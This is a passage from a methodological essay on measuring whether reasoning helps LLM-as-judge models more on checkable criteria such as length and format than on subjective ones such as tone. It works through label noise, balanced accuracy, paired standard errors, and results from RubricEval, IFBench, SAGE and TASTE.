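A program can label the first group. The others mostly need human readers, and the researcher should measure how well those readers agree. Three annotators labelled the same tenth of MCJudgeBench and reached a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement can be far lower on a criterion that requires judgment. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators scored the comprehensiveness of legal reasoning, and their agreement was only 0.09 on a similar scale, although all three ranked the systems in the same order. A researcher who knows how often the labels are wrong can partly correct the measured gain.

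Model-written labels are cheaper but risky for this comparison. Pan and colleagues had four models judge each criterion, passed the remaining disputes to two reasoning models, and discarded any item on which those two disagreed. People who checked 160 of the labels agreed with a respectable 85%, but reasoning models decided all the hard items. A reasoning judge might score well on such items partly because it tends to judge them the way the labelling models do.

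Human labels can also measure something other than what their name suggests. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* notes that in HelpSteer2, a public set of rated chatbot replies, "correctness" ratings correlate at 0.94 with overall helpfulness ratings. Correct replies may simply be more helpful, but the same correlation would appear if raters' general impression of a reply influenced both ratings (a halo effect). In that case, a gain on "correctness" would be a gain in predicting the general impression.

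For the same reason, a preference between two whole responses cannot replace labels for single criteria. The benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues used record only which response is better. If reasoning turns a wrong choice into a right one, the judge may have counted the words properly or noticed that the other response was rude, and the label would be the same either way. If both responses keep to the word limit, the preference can't be used to tell whether the judge can check that limit. A gain of 5 points in choosing the preferred response could therefore come entirely from checkable criteria, entirely from uncheckable ones, or from a large gain on one kind partly cancelled by a loss on the other.

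### Changing only the reasoning

The two judges should differ only in whether they reason first. Separately trained versions of one model are a looser match. *BenGER* (2026) compared the "Thinking" and "Instruct" versions of Qwen3-235B on German legal problems, with identical prompts and sampling settings. But on one set of cases, the Instruct version's answers averaged 1,356 words and the Thinking version's 678.

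Training on the judging task can matter even more. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Qwen3 models generally judged better with reasoning than without it, but the gap was much smaller after researchers fine-tuned both kinds of judge on another model's preferences. Someone who compared an untrained judge that didn't reason with a trained judge that did would credit reasoning with an improvement that training alone might have produced.

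Turning reasoning on or off doesn't always change how much a model reasons by much, so that amount needs checking too. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) compared five models with reasoning on and off. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could only go down to "minimal" reasoning, so its comparison was between a little reasoning and somewhat more. With reasoning on, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote an average of 33 tokens of reasoning per question (a token is a word or part of one), while Qwen3.5 wrote 2,639. A small gain for a judge that reasons for 33 tokens is weak evidence that reasoning doesn't help.

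The opposite problem is that a direct judge may reason anyway. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, tested three Qwen3 models on mathematics and science questions with reasoning off. A model used to classify the outputs detected reasoning outside its designated section in 92% to 100% of them. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, found that this leakage was rarest on yes-or-no questions and most common on open-ended ones. On open-ended questions, strictly requiring the answer alone raised the share of bare answers from near zero to about 40%, but lowered accuracy by about 15 points. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions stayed fairly stable.

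A direct judge should give a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion before any explanation, so that the explanation can't influence the verdict. The researcher should then compare the length of the judge's output on the two kinds of criterion. If the judge writes out a count to check a word limit but answers a question about tone in one word, it is already reasoning on the checkable criterion, so the measured gain from reasoning there will be too small.

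The prompt and sampling settings should otherwise stay the same. One of those settings is temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Many researchers set it to zero to get repeatable verdicts, but Madur could not do this for Claude because Anthropic's reasoning mode did not allow it. In such a case, both judges should run at a temperature that both modes accept. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because this changes the model's behaviour and can bias the score. Running each item several times and averaging the results is safer. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, a second answer per question cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and four answers cut it by half. The total reduction cannot exceed two-thirds, however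 many answers are collected, because the rest of the variance comes from which questions the test includes.

### One criterion at a time, then the whole list

Asking the judge about one criterion at a time gives the cleanest measurement because it makes a halo effect less likely. The default prompt in *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for this kind of grading, tells the judge to evaluate the criterion independently. Presenting the whole list at once is closer to how many developers use judges. The test of criterion-focus described earlier needs both methods, and Pan and colleagues ran each with and without written reasoning.

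The arrangement also changes how much a judge reasons. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, total reasoning fell by about half for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and by about a third for the Google and DeepSeek models when they received the whole list of criteria in one request. If a judge does worse with the whole list, the criteria may be interfering with each other, or the judge may be reasoning less about each one. Measuring reasoning tokens per criterion helps to distinguish these explanations.

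Some prompts let the judge answer that it cannot assess a criterion. If the researcher drops those answers, a judge that declines the hard cases will look more accurate than one that attempts them. Counting "cannot assess" answers as errors in both modes avoids this.

### The difference between the gains

The comparison comes down to one number:

D = (reasoning gain on checkable criteria) − (reasoning gain on uncheckable criteria)

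If D is positive, reasoning helped more on the checkable criteria. Several of the six explanations predict a positive D, so measuring D is only the first step in comparing them. The manipulations described earlier then show what makes D grow or shrink.

Plain accuracy is a poor measure of these gains, because responses usually meet most of their criteria. In MCJudgeBench, 555 of the 653 labels are "yes." A judge that always answered "yes" would never find a fault, yet it would be 85% accurate, better than eight of the eleven judge runs that Lee and colleagues report.

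*Balanced accuracy* removes this advantage by giving each label equal weight:

balanced accuracy = (share of met criteria judged met + share of unmet criteria judged unmet) / 2

A judge that always outputs "yes" now scores 50%. With a third label, such as "partly met," the measure averages three shares and the same judge scores 33%.

The choice of measure can change which judge looks better. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, describe two judges of safety violations, on a set where 8.3% of the responses were violations. The first caught 76% of the violations and correctly cleared 85% of the acceptable responses. The second caught 57% and cleared 92%. Plain accuracy favours the second judge, 90% to 85%, and balanced accuracy favours the first, 81% to 75%. The first is the better one for comparing AI systems. If one system's true violation rate is 10 points higher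 than another's, the first judge will report a difference of about 6 points on average and the second about 5. (The factor is the sum of the two shares minus 1, known as Youden's J, and balanced accuracy is J rescaled to run from 0 to 1.)

The choice of measure can determine whether reasoning appears to help or hurt. In Lee and colleagues' results, reasoning lowered the plain accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite from 85.5% to 83.6% but raised its macro-F1, another measure that weights the labels equally, from 0.518 to 0.569. The choice can affect D just as seriously if, for example, responses meet 95% of the checkable criteria but only 70% of the uncheckable ones.

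Balanced accuracy is less precise than plain accuracy. MCJudgeBench has only 33 "partly met" labels, so changing the verdict on one of them moves the balanced score by a full percentage point.

### An invented example

In this hypothetical example, a researcher has 400 criteria of each kind. Responses meet half the criteria of each kind, so plain and balanced accuracy are equal.

| | Direct judge | Reasoning judge | Gain | Errors removed |
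|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable | 70% | 82% | 12 points | 40% |
| Uncheckable | 70% | 73% | 3 points | 10% |

D is 12 − 3 = 9 points. We can first estimate how far chance could have moved it by treating the four accuracies as if they came from four separate samples. Each accuracy p has a variance of p(1 − p)/400. The four variances add up to 0.00191, and the square root gives D a standard error of 4.4 points. The 95% confidence interval is D plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.4 to 17.6 points, which barely excludes zero.

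But the samples are not separate, because both judges saw the same items. Both tend to get the easy items right, and that shared part cancels when we subtract one judge's score from the other's on each item. All the remaining uncertainty comes from items on which the verdict changed. If reasoning corrects a share c of the n verdicts and spoils a share s, then

gain = c − s, with variance [c + s − (c − s)²] / n

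If reasoning corrects 60 checkable verdicts and spoils 12, and corrects 32 uncheckable verdicts and spoils 20, the gains are still 12 and 3 points. Keeping track of which items changed lowers the standard error of D to 2.7 points and narrows the interval to about 3.7 to 14.3, using the same verdicts.

This calculation still assumes that the items are independent, and criteria that share a response usually aren't. If reasoning helps a judge understand a confusing response, it may correct five verdicts at once. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for this dependence tripled the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

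The usual remedy is to resample whole responses, each with all its criteria, thousands of times and see how much D varies. If reasoning improves both kinds of verdict on the same confusing responses, the two gains rise and fall together, so subtracting one from the other to get D removes some of that variation. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) instead describes a statistical model that estimates how similar the items from one text are. The model uses one average for all texts, so it can mislead when some responses have nearly duplicate criteria and others don't.

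*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also includes a comparison of two samples from the same model, where no true difference exists. The same check would work well here. A researcher could run the direct judge twice and calculate D between the runs. If the interval for D excludes zero much more often than one time in twenty, it is too narrow.

The 95% interval for the small gain on uncheckable criteria runs from about −0.5 to 6.5 points, so the data are compatible with no gain and also with a gain half as large as the one on checkable criteria. To claim that reasoning makes no practical difference on these criteria, a researcher should first decide how small a gain would count as none, then collect enough items for the whole interval to fall within that limit.

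### Allowing for room to improve

The last column of the table shows the *proportional error reduction*, which is the share of the direct judge's errors that reasoning removes, after subtracting any new ones:

proportional error reduction = gain / (100% − direct judge's accuracy)

In the example, the direct judge starts with a 30% error rate on both groups of criteria. Reasoning removes 12 of those 30 points (40%) on checkable criteria and 3 (10%) on uncheckable ones. Because the starting points are equal, room to improve cannot explain the difference. If the direct judge had started at 90% accuracy on the uncheckable criteria, the same 3 points would have been 30% of its errors, and the gap between the two groups would have shrunk from 30 percentage points to 10.

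The two measures can rank real results differently. Pan and colleagues divided their items into an easy set and a hard set, and asked Qwen2.5-32B for verdicts with and without a written rationale. The rationale raised the model's balanced accuracy more on the hard set (11.8 points, compared with 8.3 on the easy set) but removed a smaller share of the errors there (24%, compared with 41%). Both measures are valid, so a researcher should report both and be cautious when the rankings differ.

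Proportional error reduction also counts the judge's every disagreement with a wrong label as an error, so it tends to understate the benefit of reasoning on criteria with poor labels.

Another way to control for room to improve is to compare checkable and uncheckable criteria on which the direct judge is about equally accurate. The researcher should choose these criteria using a separate run of the direct judge. Some of the judge's errors in any run are due to chance, and a second attempt would correct them even without reasoning. If the researcher uses the same run to select the difficult items and as the baseline, those corrections will look like a gain from reasoning.

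## How label errors shrink a measured gain

According to the noisy-label explanation, reasoning helps as much with tone as with word counts, but label errors shrink the measured gain on tone. Unlike the other explanations, this one implies a numerical limit on how much a given rate of label error can shrink the gain.

### Random errors in yes-or-no labels

Suppose that a judge's true accuracy on a yes-or-no criterion is *a* and that a share *e* of the labels is wrong. Suppose also that the wrong labels fall at random, so they are no more common on items the judge gets wrong than on the rest. The verdict then matches the label when both are right, with probability a(1 − e), or when both are wrong, with probability (1 − a)e. (Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same answer.) Adding these gives

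observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a

Subtracting the direct judge's observed accuracy from the reasoning judge's cancels the first e:

observed gain = (1 − 2e) × true gain

The human check of Pan and colleagues' labels suggests an error rate of roughly e = 0.15. At that rate, a true rise from 70% to 80% would appear as a rise from 64% to 71%, so a 10-point gain would be measured as 7 points. A perfect judge would score only 85%.

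To recover the true gain, a researcher divides the observed gain by (1 − 2e). This also divides the standard error by (1 − 2e), so the correction does not change whether the gain is statistically significant. With e = 0.15, detecting the same true gain takes about twice as many items as with perfect labels.

Researchers usually have to estimate the error rate from how often annotators agree. If two annotators each make random errors at rate e, they agree with probability g = (1 − e)² + e², so 1 − 2e = √(2g − 1). Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, cite an agreement rate of only 66% for AlpacaFarm, a framework for studying how models learn from human feedback. If each label came from one such annotator, the factor 1 − 2e would be √0.32, or about 0.57, and a true gain of 10 points would be measured as about 6. A majority vote among several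 annotators would shrink the gain less.

The judges' scores also put an upper limit on the label error rate, e. If label errors are random, a judge can score above 1 − e only by luck. In the previous section's invented example, the reasoning judge scored 73% on uncheckable criteria, so at most 27% of those labels could be wrong. Its observed gain of 3 points could then reflect a true gain of at most 3/0.46, or about 6.5 points. The gain on checkable criteria was 12 points, so random label errors could explain only part of the difference between the two gains.

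Label errors shrink a measured gain in balanced accuracy more than one in plain accuracy. Suppose responses meet 95% of the criteria and 5% of the labels are wrong. Out of 1,000 criteria, about 48 of the 50 unmet ones are correctly labeled "unmet," but so are about 48 met ones by mistake, so half of the "unmet" labels are wrong. The measured gain would be 90% of the true gain for plain accuracy, but only about half of it for balanced accuracy.

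### When the judge and the labels share mistakes

The formula fails when the judge tends to make the same mistakes as the labels. Suppose a direct judge and a reasoning judge each get 70 of 100 items right, so the true gain is zero, and 15 of the labels are wrong. The direct judge's errors are unrelated to the label errors, so it scores about 64. But reasoning models helped make the labels, and 9 of the 15 wrong labels fall on items that the reasoning judge also gets wrong. It gains credit for those 9 and loses credit on the other 6, so it scores 70 + 9 − 6 = 73. The measured gain is therefore about 9 points, which the correction would inflate to 13.

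Human labels can produce the opposite error. Feng and colleagues argue that annotators overlook subtle mistakes in long answers and favour answers that match their own false beliefs. A direct judge might share those weaknesses. If its true accuracy is 70% and it shares 9 of the 15 label errors, it scores 73%. A reasoning judge with a true accuracy of 80% and unrelated errors scores 71%. Reasoning then appears to lower accuracy by 2 points when it has actually raised it by 10.

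This version of the noisy-label explanation is much harder to rule out, because the overall error rate is 15% in both cases. The best check is to have careful annotators review a random sample of the labels without seeing either judge's verdict. The sample has to include items on which a judge and the label agree, because any mistakes they share will be among those items.

Agreement among several models is a poor substitute for reliable labels. In *Through the Judge's Eyes* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), four models from different developers rated how engaging short stories were. Their agreement with the human ratings averaged 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement, but their agreement with one another reached 0.88. The models may have shared a bias, or the human ratings may have been noisy, and we can't tell which from the models' agreement.

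### Mistakes and real disagreement

The formula assumes that every item has a right answer, but people can disagree without anyone being mistaken. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) recorded AI safety researchers discussing research proposals they had rated differently, and used a language model to classify the reasons for the disagreements. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work, and in 6% both found the text confusing. More careful reading, more knowledge or clearer writing could have prevented these disagreements, which make up about a third of the total.

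Another 23% came from different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise. Experiments might eventually settle some of those. A further 21% came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently, and it is hard to see what could settle those. (The rest were unclear cases of how far a proposal answered its prompt, at 5%, and other reasons, at 19%.)

Suppose 60% of competent readers prefer one story and 40% prefer another. A judge that always picks the majority's favourite will match a randomly chosen reader 60% of the time. The formula still works with e = 0.4, but the corrected figure is the judge's accuracy at predicting the majority's preference, and the readers in the minority have made no error. If readers split evenly, 1 − 2e is zero and no judge can beat a coin flip. There is then no right answer, so the labels are not concealing a real gain.

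Adding annotators reduces the effect of mistakes, because a majority vote cancels many of them. When readers really disagree about which story is better, adding annotators only measures the split more precisely. For those items, it makes more sense to test whether the judge can predict what share of readers will prefer each story.

### Measuring consistency without human labels

A judge that prefers answer A to B, B to C and C to A must have made at least one mistake, whatever the right ranking is. Feng and colleagues built SAGE, a test suite that uses this idea to assess judges without human labels. It has 650 questions with six answers each, and the judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders. One measure is the share of pairs for which swapping the order changes the judge's verdict, which can be a preference or a tie. Another is the smallest number of verdicts that would have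 to change to give a consistent ranking. In the easy set, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, so they are closer in quality.

The judges normally wrote an explanation before giving a verdict. When Feng and colleagues told them to give only the verdict, most became less consistent on easy comparisons. On hard ones, weaker judges often got much worse, by 52% for one Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, while a few of the strongest, such as DeepSeek-V3, held steady or improved. This experiment compares a written explanation with none, so it provides little evidence about long reasoning. In a separate test, GPT-OSS-120B became more consistent as its reasoning effort rose from low to high.

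The results by subject are more useful here because they show whether the contrast between mathematics and other subjects still appears when no human labels are used. The table gives the percentage of hard pairs on which each judge was inconsistent. Chen and colleagues trained JudgeLRM, a reasoning judge, from Qwen2.5-7B. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model built on the same base as DeepSeek-V3.

| Subject | Qwen2.5-7B | JudgeLRM-7B | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
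|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 71.2 | 40.4 | 49.0 | 27.6 |
| Safety | 84.0 | 50.2 | 40.3 | 39.8 |
| Staying on topic | 91.1 | 81.1 | 53.3 | 43.4 |
| Factual accuracy | 84.7 | 76.5 | 45.5 | 41.0 |
| Precise instructions | 76.5 | 69.5 | 45.5 | 45.1 |

The two reasoning judges were 31 and 21 points more consistent on mathematics than their related models. The other differences were 10 points or less, except for JudgeLRM's improvement on safety. Errors in human labels cannot have produced this pattern, so the noisy-label explanation is probably incomplete. But neither comparison is a matched pair, since the models also differ in training. The pattern also disappears on the easy set, where R1's advantage over V3 was smallest in mathematics, at 0.6 points.

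A judge can be consistent without being accurate. One that always preferred the longer answer would be almost perfectly consistent and often wrong. Feng and colleagues found that less consistent models tended to make more errors on labelled items from RewardBench 2 (a rank correlation of 0.89 across thirteen models). This correlation makes consistency a reasonable guide to which models judge well, but it is weaker evidence that a change in one model's consistency reflects a change in its accuracy. Measuring the correlation also requires labels.

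Feng and colleagues also gave 50 of the questions to 20 graduate students, with different people judging the two orders of each pair of answers. Their verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones. Feng and colleagues treat this as evidence that human judgment is unreliable. That may explain some of the conflicts, but two people who want different things from an answer will also give conflicting verdicts.

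### Learning the reasons behind human ratings

If human ratings of subjective qualities were mostly noise, no method could make a judge much better at predicting them. Zhang, Gao and colleagues tried to improve these predictions by reconstructing the reasoning that people don't record when they give only a score. They had a reasoning model rate each text up to 16 times and kept the first chain of reasoning whose final rating matched the human one. They then trained small models to write that reasoning followed by the rating.

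This worked on average. For a model with 8 billion parameters, agreement with human ratings rose from 0.197 to 0.281 on Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1. A version trained on the ratings alone, without reasoning, scored 0.191. (It seems to have learned from all the tasks together, whereas the other version was trained separately for each task, so the comparison is not exact.)

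Two of the tasks used the same news summaries. One covered factual consistency, which can be checked against the article, and the other covered fluency, which is largely a matter of judgment. The version trained with reasoning beat the version trained on ratings alone by 0.08 on consistency and by 0.15 on fluency, so its advantage was, if anything, larger on the criterion that is harder to check. However, neither score was significantly better than the original model's, so the difference between the two criteria could easily be chance.

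For stories, agreement on complexity rose from 0.177 to 0.463, but agreement on engagement fell from 0.275 to 0.048. Zhang, Gao and colleagues suggest there may have been too few good examples of engagement to learn from. In a second model, based on Llama, both story scores fell slightly, although the average across all tasks rose from 0.151 to 0.216.

These results show that a judge can learn something from human ratings of subjective qualities, and that reasoning can help it do so. They do not show that the judge became more correct, because the method keeps reasoning that leads to the human rating even when that rating is a mistake. The model may have partly learned the raters' habits. The researchers also dropped the most contested items from the story, summary and translation data, which would have made a gain easier to see. The improvement came from training on each task, so it fits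 the training-match explanation at least as well as the noisy-label one.

### Expert choices between research proposals

*TASTE* comes close to the test proposed earlier for the noisy-label explanation, looking for a gain on items where careful readers agree. Ten AI safety researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. At first, they agreed on only 53% of comparisons, barely better than chance. Discussion alone did not raise this figure, but agreement reached 68% on judgments they were still strongly confident about afterwards. Baig and colleagues kept the 92 pairs with strong confidence and a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale.

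The study estimated human accuracy by comparing each label with scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the person who supplied the label. The scores matched the labels 77% of the time. A stricter method, which used only pairs that another researcher had scored in full, gave 83% but covered just 50 pairs. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels at its highest reasoning effort.

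Random label errors alone can't explain Fable 5's low score. A perfect judge would score only 60% if 40% of the labels were wrong. But a flawless second researcher would then also match only 60% of the labels, and the real researchers matched 77%. Other experts can therefore predict something in these labels that Fable 5 often misses.

A judge could score above 77%, because that figure reflects the second researcher's mistakes as well as errors in the labels. If the researcher and the labels are wrong equally often, the agreement formula puts each error rate at about 13%, so a perfect judge would score about 87%. Correcting Fable 5's score for those label errors raises it only from 60% to 64%.

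A model can score low and still benefit from reasoning. Fable 5 rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort, and from 46% to 58% when it scored one proposal at a time. None of the other four models in the effort test improved in both settings. If noisy labels were the main reason gains went undetected, selecting pairs with better labels should have revealed gains in more models. But the test is small, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, and low effort still involves some reasoning.

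Part of Fable 5's shortfall seems to come from using the wrong criterion. The researchers were instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it. The models received the same instructions but often focused on this anyway when both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it agreed with the researchers on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. That is well below 50%, and random label errors pull a judge's score towards 50% but cannot push a good judge's score below it. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points.

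All the other models Baig and colleagues tested scored close enough to 50% for chance to explain the result. They include Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the best models on general tests of AI agents. The lowest score was about 41%, but with only 92 pairs, a score somewhat below 50% may be bad luck.

The experts could also share the same errors, since all ten came from two organisations in the same field. A shared preference for certain kinds of research would raise their agreement without making their choices better. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the experts had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and that Fable 5 used few tokens and had no web search. More time might change both the labels and the models' scores.

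Another approach is to measure the results of acting on a judgment. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models design a series of AI experiments, which a fixed coding agent ran, and measured how much computation each model needed to match the best human expert. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much as the expert. This doesn't contradict *TASTE*, because designing experiments is a different task from choosing between proposals. Running the same test at several levels of reasoning effort would show whether reasoning improves this kind of taste, without relying on anyone's preferences as labels.

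## Judging whether a response follows its instructions

Real instructions often combine criteria that need judgment with criteria that can be checked objectively, as in "write a friendly product description in under 100 words." Several recent benchmarks label each criterion separately.

### Hard and soft constraints

Researchers call the requirements in an instruction *constraints*. IFEval, a benchmark that Zhou and colleagues released in 2023, made constraints easy to study by including only those that a program can mark as met or not, so it needs no judge. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) describes IFEval's 541 prompts and 25 types of constraint, which include using no commas and writing exactly 100 words.

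Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* that constraints like these are easy to measure but often have little to do with real uses. Their example is an IFEval rule about how many words must appear in capital letters. A company that wants a marketing email cares more about whether the tone is right and whether the email supports its claims, neither of which a simple program can check.

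Later benchmarks therefore mix the two kinds. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) defines *hard constraints* as those that simple rules can verify, such as length, and *soft constraints* as those that need an understanding of meaning, such as style. ("Hard" here doesn't mean difficult.) In practice, it treats only length, format and keyword constraints as hard and all others as soft.

Some soft constraints are checkable too, such as a requirement that a travel itinerary give the length of stay at every stop. Part of a gain on soft constraints may therefore come from checkable criteria, which would make the difference between the two kinds look smaller than it is.

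People can also agree well about soft constraints. Purpura and colleagues had two experts decide whether 250 responses met constraints such as using a given tone or backing up every claim. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.94, while a GPT-4o mini judge's agreement with them was 0.82 and 0.83. These figures are probably inflated, because for several of the constraints the judge passed nearly every response, and two raters who pass almost everything will usually agree.

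### Judges that miscount

Model judges can be worse at judging length than meaning, even though judging length needs no opinion. In *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues compared automatic verdicts on 1,000 constraints with those of three expert annotators. The table gives the percentage of constraints on which each method agreed with the experts.

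| Constraint | Model judge | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 71.2 | 100.0 |
| Formatting | 84.5 | 99.8 |
| Keywords | 91.0 | 100.0 |
| Meaning | 86.4 | – |
| Logical relations | 82.8 | – |

The model judge's kappa on length was only 0.48, so much of its agreement with the experts could have come from chance. A direct judge has trouble counting words because it can't write down a running total and reads text as tokens. Peng and colleagues found that even a reasoning judge did particularly badly on length and keywords, and they suggest that weak counting is the cause there too.

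The results differ in *IF-RewardBench* (2026), where Wen, Niu and colleagues tested newer judges on constraints that students or programs had labelled. Those judges generally did better on numerical and format constraints than on style and on fitting a given situation. Many of them reason by default, so reasoning may have improved their counting, though they are also stronger in other ways.

Developers can avoid the problem by using a program to check length limits. Counting still matters here because if reasoning improved it, that would support the step-execution explanation over the own-solution explanation.

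### A pilot comparison of hard and soft constraints

Peng and colleagues ran one of the most direct comparisons while choosing a method for rewarding models in training. They used IFBench, which has 444 instructions, each paired with two responses, one of which follows the instruction better. In some pairs the worse response broke only hard constraints, and in others it broke only soft ones. They judged the pairs with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model; with Qwen2.5-72B, a non-reasoning model from the same developer; and with automatically generated code. The scores are percentages of pairs judged correctly.

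| Method | Only hard constraints broken | Only soft constraints broken |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 19.7 | 45.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 31.5 | 48.1 |
| Code | 60.6 | 13.2 |
| Code for hard constraints, QwQ-32B for soft | 61.3 | 48.1 |

The reasoning model, QwQ, led Qwen2.5-72B by 11.8 points on hard constraints and 2.8 on soft ones, so D, the difference between the gains, is 9.0 points. Qwen2.5-72B had more room to improve on the hard pairs, where it made errors on 80.3%, but this does not account for the difference, because QwQ also removed a larger share of the errors there (15%, compared with 5% on soft pairs).

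All the scores in the Qwen2.5-72B row are below 50%, although guessing between two responses would score about 50%. This is probably because the methods assess each response separately and a tie counts as an error. Code cannot assess style, so it would usually pass both responses in a soft pair, and it scored far below 50% on those pairs.

Under this scoring, a judge has to pass the better response and fail the worse one, so a judge that flipped a coin for each response would get only 25% of pairs right. Qwen2.5-72B did worse than that on hard constraints, probably because it passed both responses most of the time. QwQ may have scored higher because it counted more accurately, or partly because it was more willing to fail a response, which would break more ties even if it were no better at counting.

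The two models are not a matched pair either. Qwen2.5-72B has more than twice as many parameters, which may have helped it with style and hidden part of a gain from reasoning on soft constraints. The 2.8-point lead on soft constraints is also at most 12 pairs, even if all 444 were soft. The pilot therefore suggests a larger gain on checkable criteria, but the exact value of D is unreliable.

### Form, style and tone in RubricEval

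RubricEval, by Pan and colleagues, is a much larger and more finely divided benchmark. In each of its 3,486 items, a judge decides whether one response meets one requirement, and GPT-5.1 sorted the requirements into 13 types. Pan and colleagues report accuracy by type for two judges that reason at length (OpenAI's o3-mini and gpt-oss-120b) and two that do not (GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B-Instruct). All four wrote a rationale before the verdict, so even the direct judges here gave a short explanation.

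The table pairs each direct judge with a reasoning judge and gives their accuracies as percentages. The form and style rows each cover one of the four broad groups of requirements, and every other row covers a single type.

| Requirement | GPT-4o → o3-mini | Gain | Qwen3 → gpt-oss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Form** | 67.0 → 87.3 | 20.3 | 77.6 → 87.5 | 9.9 |
| Quantity limits | 68.7 → 88.6 | 19.9 | 78.6 → 86.6 | 8.0 |
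| Order of items | 61.3 → 89.3 | 28.0 | 80.0 → 94.7 | 14.7 |
| **Style** | 74.7 → 78.5 | 3.8 | 79.2 → 86.6 | 7.4 |
| Tone | 79.0 → 79.0 | 0.0 | 79.4 → 87.0 | 7.6 |
| Grammar and language | 70.2 → 83.9 | 13.7 | 75.8 → 89.4 | 13.6 |
| Role or persona | 72.0 → 77.6 | 5.6 | 71.1 → 81.6 | 10.5 |

The first pair looks like a smaller version of the contrast between mathematics and taste. Accuracy rose by 20.3 points on form and 3.8 on style, so D is 16.5 points, and it did not rise on tone. Much of the small gain on style may come from checkable requirements, since accuracy rose by 13.7 points on grammar and language, which includes items such as "every sentence uses the future tense."

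In the second pair, the reasoning judge's gain on tone was about the same as its gain on quantity limits, and D is only 2.5 points. From this pair alone, we might conclude that reasoning helps with everything.

Part of the conflict comes from GPT-4o's unusual weakness on form, its worst group. Qwen3-235B-Instruct, also a direct judge, scored 10.6 points higher there. That gap is about half of o3-mini's lead over GPT-4o on form, so long reasoning may not be responsible for that half of the lead.

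Qwen3 may have counted items in its rationale, which would shrink the gain on form in the second pair but not the gain on tone. The published scores don't show whether it did.

The gain on tone in the second pair is just as hard to attribute to reasoning. Qwen3 and gpt-oss-120b come from different companies, and gpt-oss-120b may have learned more about tone in training. o3-mini may have learned less about tone than GPT-4o, in which case reasoning could have helped it catch up and the measured gain would still be zero.

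Equal starting points make the first pair more informative. GPT-4o scored between 70% and 73% on seven of the 13 types, so o3-mini had almost the same room to improve on all of them:

| Requirement | GPT-4o | Gain with o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar and language | 70.2 | 13.7 |
| Leaving out certain content | 71.4 | 12.5 |
| Conditions ("if X, do Y") | 71.8 | 9.1 |
| Including certain content | 72.3 | 8.3 |
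| Role or persona | 72.0 | 5.6 |
| Staying on topic | 72.9 | 5.5 |
| General quality | 72.5 | 2.7 |

The gains are larger towards the top of the table, where a reader can check most requirements against the text, and smaller where the reader has to make a judgment. Room to improve cannot explain this ordering. In the second pair, however, quantity limits and tone started within a point of each other and gained almost the same amount, so room to improve could explain those gains. I would put more weight on the first pair if its two models were more alike. OpenAI has not published the size of either.

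### Could bad labels explain the missing gain on style?

The noisy-label explanation says that o3-mini really did improve as much on style as on form, and that wrong labels hid most of the improvement. Random label errors shrink a gain by a factor of 1 − 2e, where e is the share of wrong labels. If the form labels were perfect, shrinking a true gain of 20.3 points to 3.8 would require

1 − 2e = 3.8 / 20.3 ≈ 0.19, so e ≈ 0.41

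About 41% of the style labels would have to be wrong, but people who checked a sample of labels of all types agreed with 85% of them. The sample was too small to give a reliable figure for style alone, but the judges' scores rule out such a high error rate, because if 41% of the labels were wrong at random, even a perfect judge would score about 59% on style, and all four judges scored above 74%.

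The best of them, gpt-oss-120b, scored 86.6% on style, so at most about 13% of those labels can be wrong at random. Correcting for that many errors would raise o3-mini's gain on style from 3.8 points to about 5.2, still far below its gain on form.

Errors that the judges share with the labels are harder to rule out. Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, settled the labels for the more difficult 42% of the items, and if gpt-oss-120b makes some of the same mistakes, they might have inflated its gain on tone. But o3-mini, which is also from OpenAI, gained nothing on tone, so shared mistakes don't obviously explain why the two pairs' results differ.

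### The same model with reasoning on and off

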